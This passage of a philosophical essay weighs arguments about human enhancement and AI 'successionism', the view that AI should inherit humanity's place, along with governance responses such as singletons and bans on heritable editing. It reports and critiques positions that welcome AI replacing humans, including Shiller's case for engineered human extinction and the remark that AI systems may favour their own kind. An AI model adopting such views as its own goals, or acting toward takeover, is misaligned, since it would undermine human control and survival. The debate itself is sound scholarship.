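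This reply refutes the claim that chosen genes leave a person with fewer options, but it is weaker against Habermas's point about the relationship between parent and child. Someone who is tripped by another person has a complaint that someone who trips over a root does not, even if the bruise is the same. The seriousness of the daughter's complaint depends on what her parents chose. A gene that made her seven feet tall would push her towards basketball and make many ordinary things awkward, while higher general intelligence would help with almost any plan she might form. Habermas's argument is therefore strongest against specialised designs and weakest against the broad improvements that parents would want for a child who has to compete with AI. Once safe editing is available, leaving the genes alone is also a decision, and an unedited daughter could ask her parents to justify it.

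Habermas's argument applies only to people whom others have designed. It does not apply to an adult who chooses a brain implant for herself, and it is not an objection to AI.

### Agar on what radical enhancement would cost

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. Blackford reports that Agar's reference points for what is currently possible are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's athletic ability and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Gene editing that made someone as fast as today's elite athletes could be moderate, but an implant that let her run like a cheetah would be radical.

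Agar's case against radical enhancement is mostly about prudence:

1. Much of what a person values depends on having roughly human abilities, including friendships, family life, and shared interests such as sport and science.
2. Someone with vastly greater abilities would find these things dull and lose touch with the people she now loves.
3. She should decide by the values she has now, not by those she would acquire afterwards.
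4. So it is rational for her to refuse.

After radical enhancement, a father who enjoys playing chess with his daughter would foresee her every move. Agar, as Brennan summarises him, also worries that the father's old life would come to seem so insignificant that he would gradually forget it, in effect killing his past self. Unenhanced people would lose something too. Scientists among them would have to accept explanations of the universe that they could not understand, and spectators would struggle to care about feats so far beyond anything they could imagine doing.

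Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, accuses Agar of arguing in a circle. He says that being human doesn't oblige us to stay human. Our ancestors passed through many earlier forms, and nobody has shown that the present one is ideal. It is also unclear what we would be preserving, since a person full of implants could still have an ordinary human genome.

Agar has a good answer to the charge of circularity, because he doesn't need to claim that the human form is ideal. A woman can turn down a job abroad because she cares about her friends at home, without believing that her town is the best in the world. But this makes the argument depend on a person's attachments, and someone with few ties and a great deal of curiosity may have no such reason to refuse enhancement. Blackford mentions the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely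 human".

Blackford thinks we probably have to choose by our present desires and values, but those values already include some openness to change. People emigrate or have children knowing that it will alter what they care about. He doesn't think this fully settles the matter for radical enhancement, and sees some reason to proceed in small steps. Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that growing up also profoundly changes a person's mind, and nobody thinks this is bad for children. The comparison is only partly convincing, because growing up makes a child more like the adults she loves, while radical enhancement would make an adult less like her family unless they all changed together.

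Brennan proposes one moderate step per generation to avoid this loss. He also requires each enhancement to have only a moderate effect relative to the person's own baseline, which doctors would measure at age two or later. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood. A girl born after ten rounds of enhancement could receive all ten before she had a settled self, and she would still be fairly similar to her parents, who had nine. Falao likewise thinks Agar could accept gradual change over many generations.

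Spreading enhancement over several generations answers Agar's argument as he states it, since nobody would be cut off from their own past or family. It does less to satisfy someone who values the human form itself, because the last generation would differ from people today just as much as if the change had happened overnight. It also worsens the problem Habermas raises, because sparing a child a disruptive change later requires other people to make most of the decisions about her abilities before she can speak.

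### Cohen on keeping what is already valuable

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that existing valuable things deserve some protection even against better replacements. His reason was that valuing a thing partly means wanting that very thing to last, not just wanting a certain amount of value in the world. On this view, a village has a reason to keep its old church even if replacing it with a slightly finer one would add beauty. The protection isn't absolute, since a large enough improvement can justify a loss. Cohen, a socialist, also made clear that he didn't want to conserve injustice.

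The argument extends easily to people. Humanity exists and is valuable, which is a reason to keep it even if posthumans would be wiser and happier. Unlike Fukuyama's argument, this one doesn't depend on a disputed human essence, and it doesn't assume that the present human form is the best available.

The main difficulty for Cohen's argument is that enhancement need not destroy anything. An unenhanced woman survives when her neighbours edit their children, and the unenhanced species survives as long as enough people decline enhancement. The argument might then require very little. But some human practices need many participants. A language, for example, dies out when too few people speak it, even if nobody has harmed the last speakers. If ordinary conversation, schooling and work at human speed are valuable, protecting them could require whole communities of unenhanced people.

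One could also object that, by the same argument, our distant ancestors should have stayed as they were. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Cohen could reply that the tribe had a reason to stay as it was, but that the gains outweighed it. The gains from radical change might also outweigh our own reason to stay as we are, so his argument counts against such change without ruling it out.

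### Williams on taking our own side

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) argues that people may be loyal to fellow humans without showing that humans matter more than other beings from some neutral point of view, as those who put humans first often feel they must. Williams held that all our judgements of importance come from within human life. The universe has no point of view from which humans could matter, or from which their mattering to one another could be condemned.

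Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone committed to strict impartiality might have to examine their case and perhaps agree. He thought the only question left at that point was which side you are on.

Savulescu attacked this preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009). He argued that racists also favour their own group and feel no need to justify it to outsiders. If what matters about a being is that it can think, feel and make plans, then its species is as irrelevant as its skin colour. IEET's *Humanism for personhood* calls such favouritism "human-racism" and argues for extending rights to all persons, whether ape, human, posthuman or machine.

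Williams had tried to answer this comparison with racism. Racists usually support their preference with further claims, for instance about intelligence or character, which turn out to be rationalisations. By contrast, people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger and see no need to add anything. People do reason differently in the two cases, but a preference can be unfair even when it is openly stated.

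A better defence of favouring humans distinguishes giving your own side extra help from denying others their rights. A mother may spend her savings on her own child instead of a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's kidney. Favouring humans within this limit would allow people to resist Williams's aliens and put human survival first, but not to enslave a posthuman. Savulescu's comparison seems right about enslavement.

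Williams's loyalty to "our side" includes the edited children next door, because they belong to the human species. If the woman limited that loyalty to unenhanced people, she would be favouring one group of humans over another, which is very close to the prejudice Savulescu describes. Williams therefore gives her a reason to side with people against AI, but not with unenhanced people against enhanced ones.

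If humans may favor humans because there is no neutral standpoint from which to condemn them, then posthumans may favor posthumans, and AI systems may favor AI systems, for the same reason. A weaker group usually benefits more from rules that bind both sides than from letting each side favor its own.

### The reversal test

Some resistance to enhancement may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for what we already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted to switch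 to the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. Someone might say it would be bad to raise average intelligence by seven IQ points, because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to lower it by seven points. If they say that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present average is better than anything slightly above or below it. That could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, because average intelligence could have settled at many other levels. If they can't explain why the present level is best, there is reason to suspect bias.

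Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments for keeping human intelligence at its present level. First, evolution may have found the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. But our ancestors didn't need algebra, and large brains, which use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, were a greater burden to them than to us. Second, the difficulty of changing might outweigh the benefits, which is a plausible reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. Third, the risks might be too great, though greater intelligence could also help people deal with pandemics and other dangers. Fourth, perhaps we owe benefits only to people who will exist anyway, and have no duty to create cleverer ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit too, for instance from new cures and better care in old age.

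They accept that the test doesn't favour every change. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and buildings for no obvious benefit, so it makes sense to leave average height alone.

Bostrom and Ord address the costs of change more directly with a thought experiment. A chemical leaks into the water supply and lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors restore it with a safe and permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. If it is good to end up cleverer this way, they argue, it would probably have been good to use the therapy without the accident.

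Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked one way to meet its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord themselves limit the test to judgements about consequences, so it can't settle whether an enhancement violates someone's rights.

The strength of Fukuyama's argument depends on who gets the enhancement. If everyone gained seven points, people would be as similar as before, so the argument from equality would give no reason to object. If only the rich gained, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether he would like the rich to suffer slight brain damage instead, since that would narrow the gap. He could answer that equal rights require differences in ability to stay small, as they already are, but not to disappear. This is a reasonable explanation, so the argument still counts against unequal enhancement, but he would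 also have to show that the harm to equality outweighs the benefits. Bostrom and Ord ask, for comparison, whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read until everyone could.

Habermas can also pass the reversal test. For his argument, the question is whether parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. He wants to confine genetic technology to therapy, which would presumably mean ending the embryo selection for IQ that companies already sell, so he doesn't treat the present amount of parental control as ideal. Bostrom and Ord say much the same about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who wants parents to be more "open to the unbidden".

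The test has less force against Agar, because he objects to very large changes. It would be surprising if the best level of intelligence lay within a point or two of the present average, but much less so if it lay within a hundred. Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less conclusive in such cases. Agar can also explain why a large change in either direction would be bad. People have built their lives around the abilities they have, so radical enhancement could cut them off from their past and their families, as severe dementia does. His argument therefore still applies to sudden, radical enhancement, but he can't use it against each small step in Brennan's programme.

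Cohen questions whether a preference for the status quo is always a bias. Jacob Nebel developed this point in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), arguing that it can be rational to prefer what we have if existing valuable things deserve extra weight. But an average IQ is not valuable in the way that a person or a village church is. When the poison disappears from the water, nobody loses anything they treasured. So Cohen's argument helps defend particular people and ways of life, but does little to defend the present level of human ability.

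Williams's argument appeals to loyalty to other humans rather than to their abilities, and a person can have that loyalty while hoping that they all become cleverer.

### From existing to ruling

| Argument | What it mainly protects | Whom it would keep in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | Equal rights, and so the chance for unenhanced people to live well | All citizens together, enhanced or not |
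| Habermas | Children, from other people's designs | Nobody in particular, though unenhanced people would stay the majority if most parents complied |
| Agar | The experiences and relationships of people alive now | Nobody in particular |
| Cohen | The existence of valuable people and ways of life | Perhaps humans, if self-government is one of the things worth keeping |
| Williams | Humans as a group, including enhanced ones | Humans instead of AI, if their safety or freedom requires it |

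Even Williams's argument needs another premise to justify human control. His aliens want to get rid of humanity, so fighting them is a matter of survival. If they instead governed well and let everyone keep their homes, loyalty to humans wouldn't settle whether to resist. People would also need to believe that governing themselves is valuable, or that they would be unsafe under rulers they could not remove. The fate of the Cherokee makes the second belief reasonable, and that belief is probably the best reason to want people to be in control as well as to live well. But it supports control only as a way to keep people safe, so it would be a weaker reason if unenhanced people had some other reliable protection.

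Fukuyama's principle of equal rights gives unenhanced and enhanced people a share in ruling, so neither group may govern without the other. He is more protective of human control when the rival is AI. He told Walker that the main issue is whether people will delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and he suspects they will. He also thinks that political judgement depends on local knowledge and lived experience, which he believes would be very hard for a computer to acquire. This argument for human rule rests on competence, so it holds only as long as people are better at politics than AI.

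Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that humans should lead even if AI becomes better at almost everything. In his view, only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear and love, and only beings that feel these things can fully understand what their actions do to others. He considers this understanding necessary for a reliable system of ethics. He also thinks a nervous system has to grow and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one, so AI can never be properly qualified to lead. He compares an AI that would imitate empathy perfectly to a psychopath who has learned to seem kind.

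The argument would give people a reason to keep setting society's goals after machines had taken over the work, but its premises are doubtful. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Tyrants have central nervous systems, so having one is clearly not enough to qualify someone to lead. No one knows whether electronics could support feelings, so the claim that they never could is much too strong. Even if Stewart is right, genetically enhanced people also have nervous systems, so on his account they are as well qualified to lead as unenhanced people.

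None of these arguments entitles unenhanced people to rule over enhanced ones. The closest is the prediction by Annas, Andrews and Isasi that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people. If that were likely, unenhanced people could be safe only by preventing posthumans from existing or by keeping power over them. Bostrom rejects the prediction, but he says that anyone who creates a being capable of taking over the planet must make sure it has humane inclinations. The danger is more plausible when the posthumans are few, extremely powerful and unrelated to anyone else than when they are two clever children the woman has known since they were born.

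## Arguments for welcoming successors

The woman in the imagined town might be glad to see the genetically edited children next door run the town one day, but horrified at leaving it to an AI. Many people who look forward to the end of human rule would react the same way, while others think the AI would be the better successor.

### Transformed humans or AI built from scratch

Journalists now use "AI successionism" for the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the term covers only one of two groups. AI successionists want engineers to build new minds that displace us, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. The other group wants posthumans to be transformed versions of humans. Sam Altman, for instance, signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised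 if he dies too early to merge with a machine.

Torres opposes both. A person could in theory want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace anybody, which Torres calls the coexistence view. But Torres expects that posthumans who ran the world would find ordinary people useless and in the way, and would soon replace them, so Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" very widely. That seems unfair to people who sincerely hope for coexistence, and Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Torres's prediction could still be right, although pensioners and small states have kept their place in the world despite being of little use to those who could displace them.

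The case for welcoming enhanced people differs from the case for welcoming AI. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, quotes Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman, which asks readers to imagine a 170th birthday on which they feel stronger than ever and have invented new forms of art. Readers can want that life for themselves. Nobody now alive could live the life of an AI built from scratch, so its supporters have to argue that it would be our child, that nobody can stop it, or that its life would be good from an impartial point of view.

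In practice, the line between enhanced people and AI may blur. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with merged minds, people who transform themselves to stay ahead will either fall behind or give up so much of their brains that they hardly differ from an AI.

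### Who wants AI to inherit the world

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Her 2026 Vox article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, mentions guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The guests disagreed. A biologist hoped to merge with AI but expected only a select group of people to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said he could accept human extinction because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

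Samuel considers the view highly influential. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Guillaume Verdon, who started the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, says he has no particular allegiance to biology. But the event's guest list shows only that influential people are interested, and at least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went to argue that AI should remain a tool.

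Musk now sounds closer to Page. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. Torres (2026) collects reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean a successor species. That is the natural reading, since a bootloader has nothing left to do once the operating system is running. But one sentence doesn't establish whether Musk expects people to die out or just to stop mattering.

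Torres claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital minds. The symposium's guests are exceptions, but Torres is very probably right about most people. The evidence about AI researchers is indirect. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. A researcher could give that answer and still welcome a successor that turned out well.

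In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that the idea might spread because AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about. An ideology can relieve that pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well explain why someone who builds AI for a living finds the idea attractive, but it doesn't refute the idea, because people sometimes believe true things for comfort.

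### Children of the mind

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument that AI would be our child. People inherit culture as well as genes, he argued. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but machines carry more of it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without us, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec didn't see this as oblivion. He pointed out that our genes usually survive in our children and relatives, whereas much of what a person has worked hard to learn dies with them.

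Ten years later, Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values" (quoted in The Futurist, 1999). The comparison with children depends heavily on this prediction, and so does Robin Hanson's similar argument. Moravec also expected some people to upload themselves, so he fits partly into both of Torres's groups.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher gives a more self-interested reason to want such children. He argues that they could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by securing a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. A cancer researcher might see little point in her work if she knew that nobody would live after her. But machines don't get cancer, so a collective afterlife of machines would do little to give her work a point. The argument works better for a novelist if the machines would enjoy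 reading novels.

### Sutton on why succession is inevitable

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented with it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or shared view decides how the world should be run, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

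The first claim is true today, but the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone shows that governments can agree on a particular danger without agreeing on much else. The last claim is doubtful for small differences in intelligence, since the cleverest people seldom run countries, but it is more plausible if the gap is enormous. Even if all four claims are right, they only imply that succession will happen. It could still be worth delaying, just as people see doctors even though everyone dies eventually.

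Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming successors. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. Designers who understood how intelligence works could change it deliberately, whereas parents can make intelligent children without understanding it. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends embracing this transition "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

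Patel replied that kinship would not settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over states or nuclear weapons. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, and thought people should concentrate on their own lives and families. He also said that change should be voluntary. But it is hard to see how an inevitable succession could be voluntary for those who would refuse it, and people might lose the lives and families he thought they should concentrate on.

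### Making room for better lives

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts from the widely shared belief that it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for a comparatively small gain. Yet those who suffer from the warming would otherwise never have existed, because our choice will also affect which people are born. We therefore seem to have duties to the future that aren't duties to particular individuals. Shiller argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we have a similar reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. This argument doesn't assume that succession is inevitable or that AIs are our children.

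He then assumes that engineers will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. Such beings would have better lives and could need less land and energy. He concludes that once we can build them, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" so that they can use the resources.

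He means a gradual dwindling, without force or suicide. The last people would have one another and their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether doing this would be our duty or merely the decent thing to do.

One objection is that people could improve themselves instead, as Torres's other group hopes. Shiller replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The slow pace of biological enhancement since 2017 supports the first part of his reply. Another objection is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. He answers, much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that if problems such as gambling did make life better, engineers could give them to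 artificial beings. He tells those who value humanity for the sake of diversity that artificial beings could be more varied than people, and that a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

The argument applies only if being replaced is a comparatively small sacrifice for us, but many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. Shiller would answer that they could have artificial ones. A commenter on Alexander's essay similarly asked why someone who would care about an adopted child's future shouldn't care about the future of a child built from electronic components. Adoption does show that love doesn't require shared genes. But adoptive parents raise a human child, with a human childhood, and nobody knows how many of them would be content with something else.

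Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, reach similar conclusions without starting from children. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that some of them see great value in futures where human experience has become negligible or disappeared. One such future consists of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. From a strictly impartial point of view, a peaceful human decline means losing the good experiences people would otherwise have had, and anything that replaces those with enough better ones is an improvement. The research group Forethought argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal by default, so AIs that pursued the good would only have to do better than that.

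*Why I am not a successionist* rejects this kind of bargain. It imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with chimps evolving into humans, and prefers a future for our actual descendants even if it contains less total well-being. This is a form of the partiality Bernard Williams defended. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* points out that a more impartial defence of humanity is difficult, because something else might have more of whatever we say makes human life valuable. Samuel answers, much as Williams does, that value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us", but conscious AIs could give the same answer.

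### Whether the successors would feel anything

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asks, shouldn't we let it? In a series of interviews, he explores what kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. He titled his conversation with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

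Whether successors would be conscious matters a great deal to the case for welcoming them. Bostrom's rich society without conscious inhabitants would benefit no one. Sutton's prediction doesn't depend on consciousness, because an unconscious system could gain resources just as well. But he also said, in a debate described in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, which is much easier to believe if they can feel.

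Shiller accepts that it is reasonable to doubt artificial consciousness, and especially to doubt that we could ever know about it, but he sketches an argument that we could. If artificial parts did everything neurons do and engineers connected them in the right way, the result would act as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it had experiences too. The argument is more persuasive for a close copy of a brain than for other kinds of AI. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. The most plausible conscious artificial successors may therefore be uploads, which belong with the transformed humans.

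Suppose the same resources could support either people or artificial minds, and that the artificial minds would have ten times as much well-being if they were conscious and none if they weren't. An impartial comparison of expected well-being then favours replacing people if the chance of consciousness is above one in ten. If the artificial minds would have a thousand times as much, a chance just over one in a thousand is enough. This leads to the strange conclusion that someone who expected vast benefits could support replacing humanity while nearly certain that nobody would be left to feel anything.

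The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If people stayed in the lead for another century while researchers studied consciousness, a future that might last millions of years would start a century later. But replacing people with machines that turned out to feel nothing could be permanent.

### What would make a successor worth having

Hanson expects competition to decide who inherits the future, and Faggella titled their interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. Hanson is right that a successor that soon died out would not carry anything very far, but being adaptive is not enough to make a successor worthy. Rats that reach a remote island often wipe out its ground-nesting birds, and nobody thinks the island is better off as a result. If worth simply meant fitness, even a virus that replaced us would be a worthy successor.

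Alexander tells two stories to show how much depends on what the successors are like. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between by default. He would find it easier to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals. He also worries that art and music might disappear. Some human art may come from a drive to impress others, and music may be an accident of how our brains work, so a mind optimised only for some other goal might have no use for either.

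Some readers thought he was being parochial. One asked why it should matter, if the successors were full of joy, whether that joy came from anything we would recognise as art. Others answered that joy is only a sign that a life is going well, and that filling the universe with joy alone would miss what matters. The advocates are divided too, because hedonium would satisfy someone who cares only about pleasure but disappoint anyone who hoped for new philosophy or new forms of love.

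Shiller's second assumption is that engineers could easily leave our vices out of AI. Perhaps they could, but if Hendrycks is right about competition, companies and armies might pay for ruthless AI. Sutton's age of design doesn't avoid this problem, because companies compete over designs. The qualities that Faggella and Shiller admire would survive only if they happened to be useful or somebody protected them. The title of Faggella's interview with Joe Carlsmith, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, suggests aiming for a civilisation instead of a single worthy AI. A civilisation could keep arguing about what is worth preserving, whereas the designers of a single AI would have to get the answer right in advance.

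### People who have not agreed

Part of Alexander would resist being replaced even by successors that were conscious, happy and good. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would fight them. He explains this by the basic rights to life, liberty and property. If the aliens are willing to violate those rights, he says, they aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

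One reader suspected that the example is convincing because people are used to thinking that invaders should be resisted. Resistance usually makes sense because it deters the next invader, but humanity could lose its place to AI only once, so there would be no later takeover to deter. On this view, people should resist only if doing so causes less suffering than it prevents. Deterrence probably explains part of our reaction, but a surgeon who killed one patient to save five others would still wrong that patient, even with no chance of being found out or imitated. Shiller's own proposal is consistent with this, since it forbids acting against the wishes of people now alive.

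A voluntary population decline might never finish. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8.3 billion people would become about 8 million in ten generations, or 250 years. But if one person in 10,000 ignored the plan, and these 830,000 people and their descendants had four children per couple, there would be 6.8 billion of them after 13 generations. To keep humans to a token number, somebody would have to deny them land or stop them from having children, but Shiller says he isn't claiming that anyone should be barred from having natural children.

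Competition could shrink the population without anyone ordering it, if it made housing too expensive for young couples to have children. That decline would pass Alexander's test, because nobody used force, but on Olsaretti's account the couples would not have forgone children voluntarily. People who would accept a peaceful decline need to say whether this one counts as peaceful.

Alexander ends by arguing that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. An AI that good would presumably notice that most people want their families to continue, and it might decline to take humanity's place.

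## Ways of governing the change

An AI moral enough to choose not to take humanity's place would solve much of the problem, but nobody can count on getting one. Other proposals would tax those who are winning the competition, ban some of the competitors or slow them down, and all of these need someone with the power to enforce them.

### Bostrom's taxes and the case for a singleton

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* considers two ways to protect what he calls eudaemonic agents, minds that stay conscious and keep interests outside work. A society could stop ruthlessly efficient types from arising, or it could change conditions so that eudaemonic agents can compete with them.

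Bostrom rejects the first as a main strategy. New types would still appear as minds learned, and the strategy would also require that people alive today who would gladly copy themselves without limit disappear from the population. He sees no way to achieve this that is both practical and ethical. But he thinks a law against one clearly dangerous type, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, could help.

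The second approach uses laws and institutions, which already help to determine who thrives. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental faculties, but they would then lose the most efficient way to do many tasks. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. Uploads would then outsource only where the gain was larger than the tax. Efficient agents would still exist, and eudaemonic agents could benefit from their work.

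Bostrom doubts that it would be enough for people who value this way of life to pay for it themselves. Efficient agents might steal from eudaemonic ones or claim unowned resources in space first. Some eudaemonic agents might have children who cared only about efficiency. Even if a million people wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each could reason that one contribution would make no difference, and then nobody would pay.

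He doesn't say how high the tax would have to be, but the earlier growth example gives an idea. Unenhanced people's wealth grew at 5% a year and everyone else's at 15%. Suppose a government taxes the faster group's wealth each year and gives the money to unenhanced people, who invest it. Their share stays constant if

tax rate = (h − g) × s

where h and g are the faster and slower growth rates and s is the share to protect.

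| Share to protect | Yearly tax on the other group's wealth | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 14% |

A small share is therefore cheap to protect. If unenhanced people spent the money instead of investing it, though, their share would keep falling.

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single highest power, could sustain such a policy. A country that protects less efficient agents grows more slowly than its rivals, and it may abandon the policy early because it expects to fall behind. On the figures above, a country that protected a 50% share would grow at 10% a year, while a rival whose faster group owned nearly everything would grow at almost 15%. If they started level, the first country would have less than a tenth of their combined wealth after 50 years. A country that protected a 10% share would still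 have nearly two fifths. A modest guarantee could therefore last a long time without a singleton, unless uploads that double their numbers in days made the gap in growth much wider.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Bostrom thinks it could leave most of life alone. It could also let society change, by allowing experiments and intervening if one turned out to threaten its constitution. But this works only if it notices the threat in time, so a cautious singleton would have a reason to ban harmless experiments too.

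Tyranny is the more serious danger. Bostrom admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states have tended to soften when their leaders died, and when their subjects could see that freer neighbours lived better. A world government would have no neighbours, and enhancements that greatly extended its ruler's life would put off the softening that a leader's death can bring. A treaty against a single danger, like the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, is much safer because countries stay independent in everything else, but they can also withdraw from it.

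Even a benevolent singleton of the kind Bostrom describes might do little for the woman in the imagined town, because it would protect eudaemonic agents, and her enhanced neighbours are eudaemonic agents as much as she is.

### Treaties and laws against heritable changes

The bioethicists Annas, Andrews and Isasi, who feared violence between posthumans and ordinary people, proposed a treaty in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002). Countries that joined would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberately altered inheritable genes. They argued that because altering the species concerns everybody, only a body representing the whole world should be able to decide to do it, not a scientist, company or single country. Such a rule would give unenhanced people, who are nearly everyone today, something close to a veto.

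No such treaty exists, and it would have blocked only one route to enhancement. It would not have covered embryo selection, which changes no genes, or brain implants in adults, which their children do not inherit. It also would not have restrained AI.

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997) is the nearest thing in force to an international limit on genetic enhancement. It allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. The first condition rules out gene therapy to enhance healthy adults. About thirty countries have ratified the convention, but Britain and Germany never signed it.

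National laws go further than the treaties. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who edited the embryos that became Lulu and Nana, to three years in prison, and China added the offence to its criminal code in 2021. The United States has a weaker restriction. Since 2015, Congress has used yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, and the restriction would lapse if a future Congress left it out.

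Proposed moratoriums on heritable editing would delay it, not ban it permanently. In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed that countries pledge to allow no heritable editing for perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself following public debate. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

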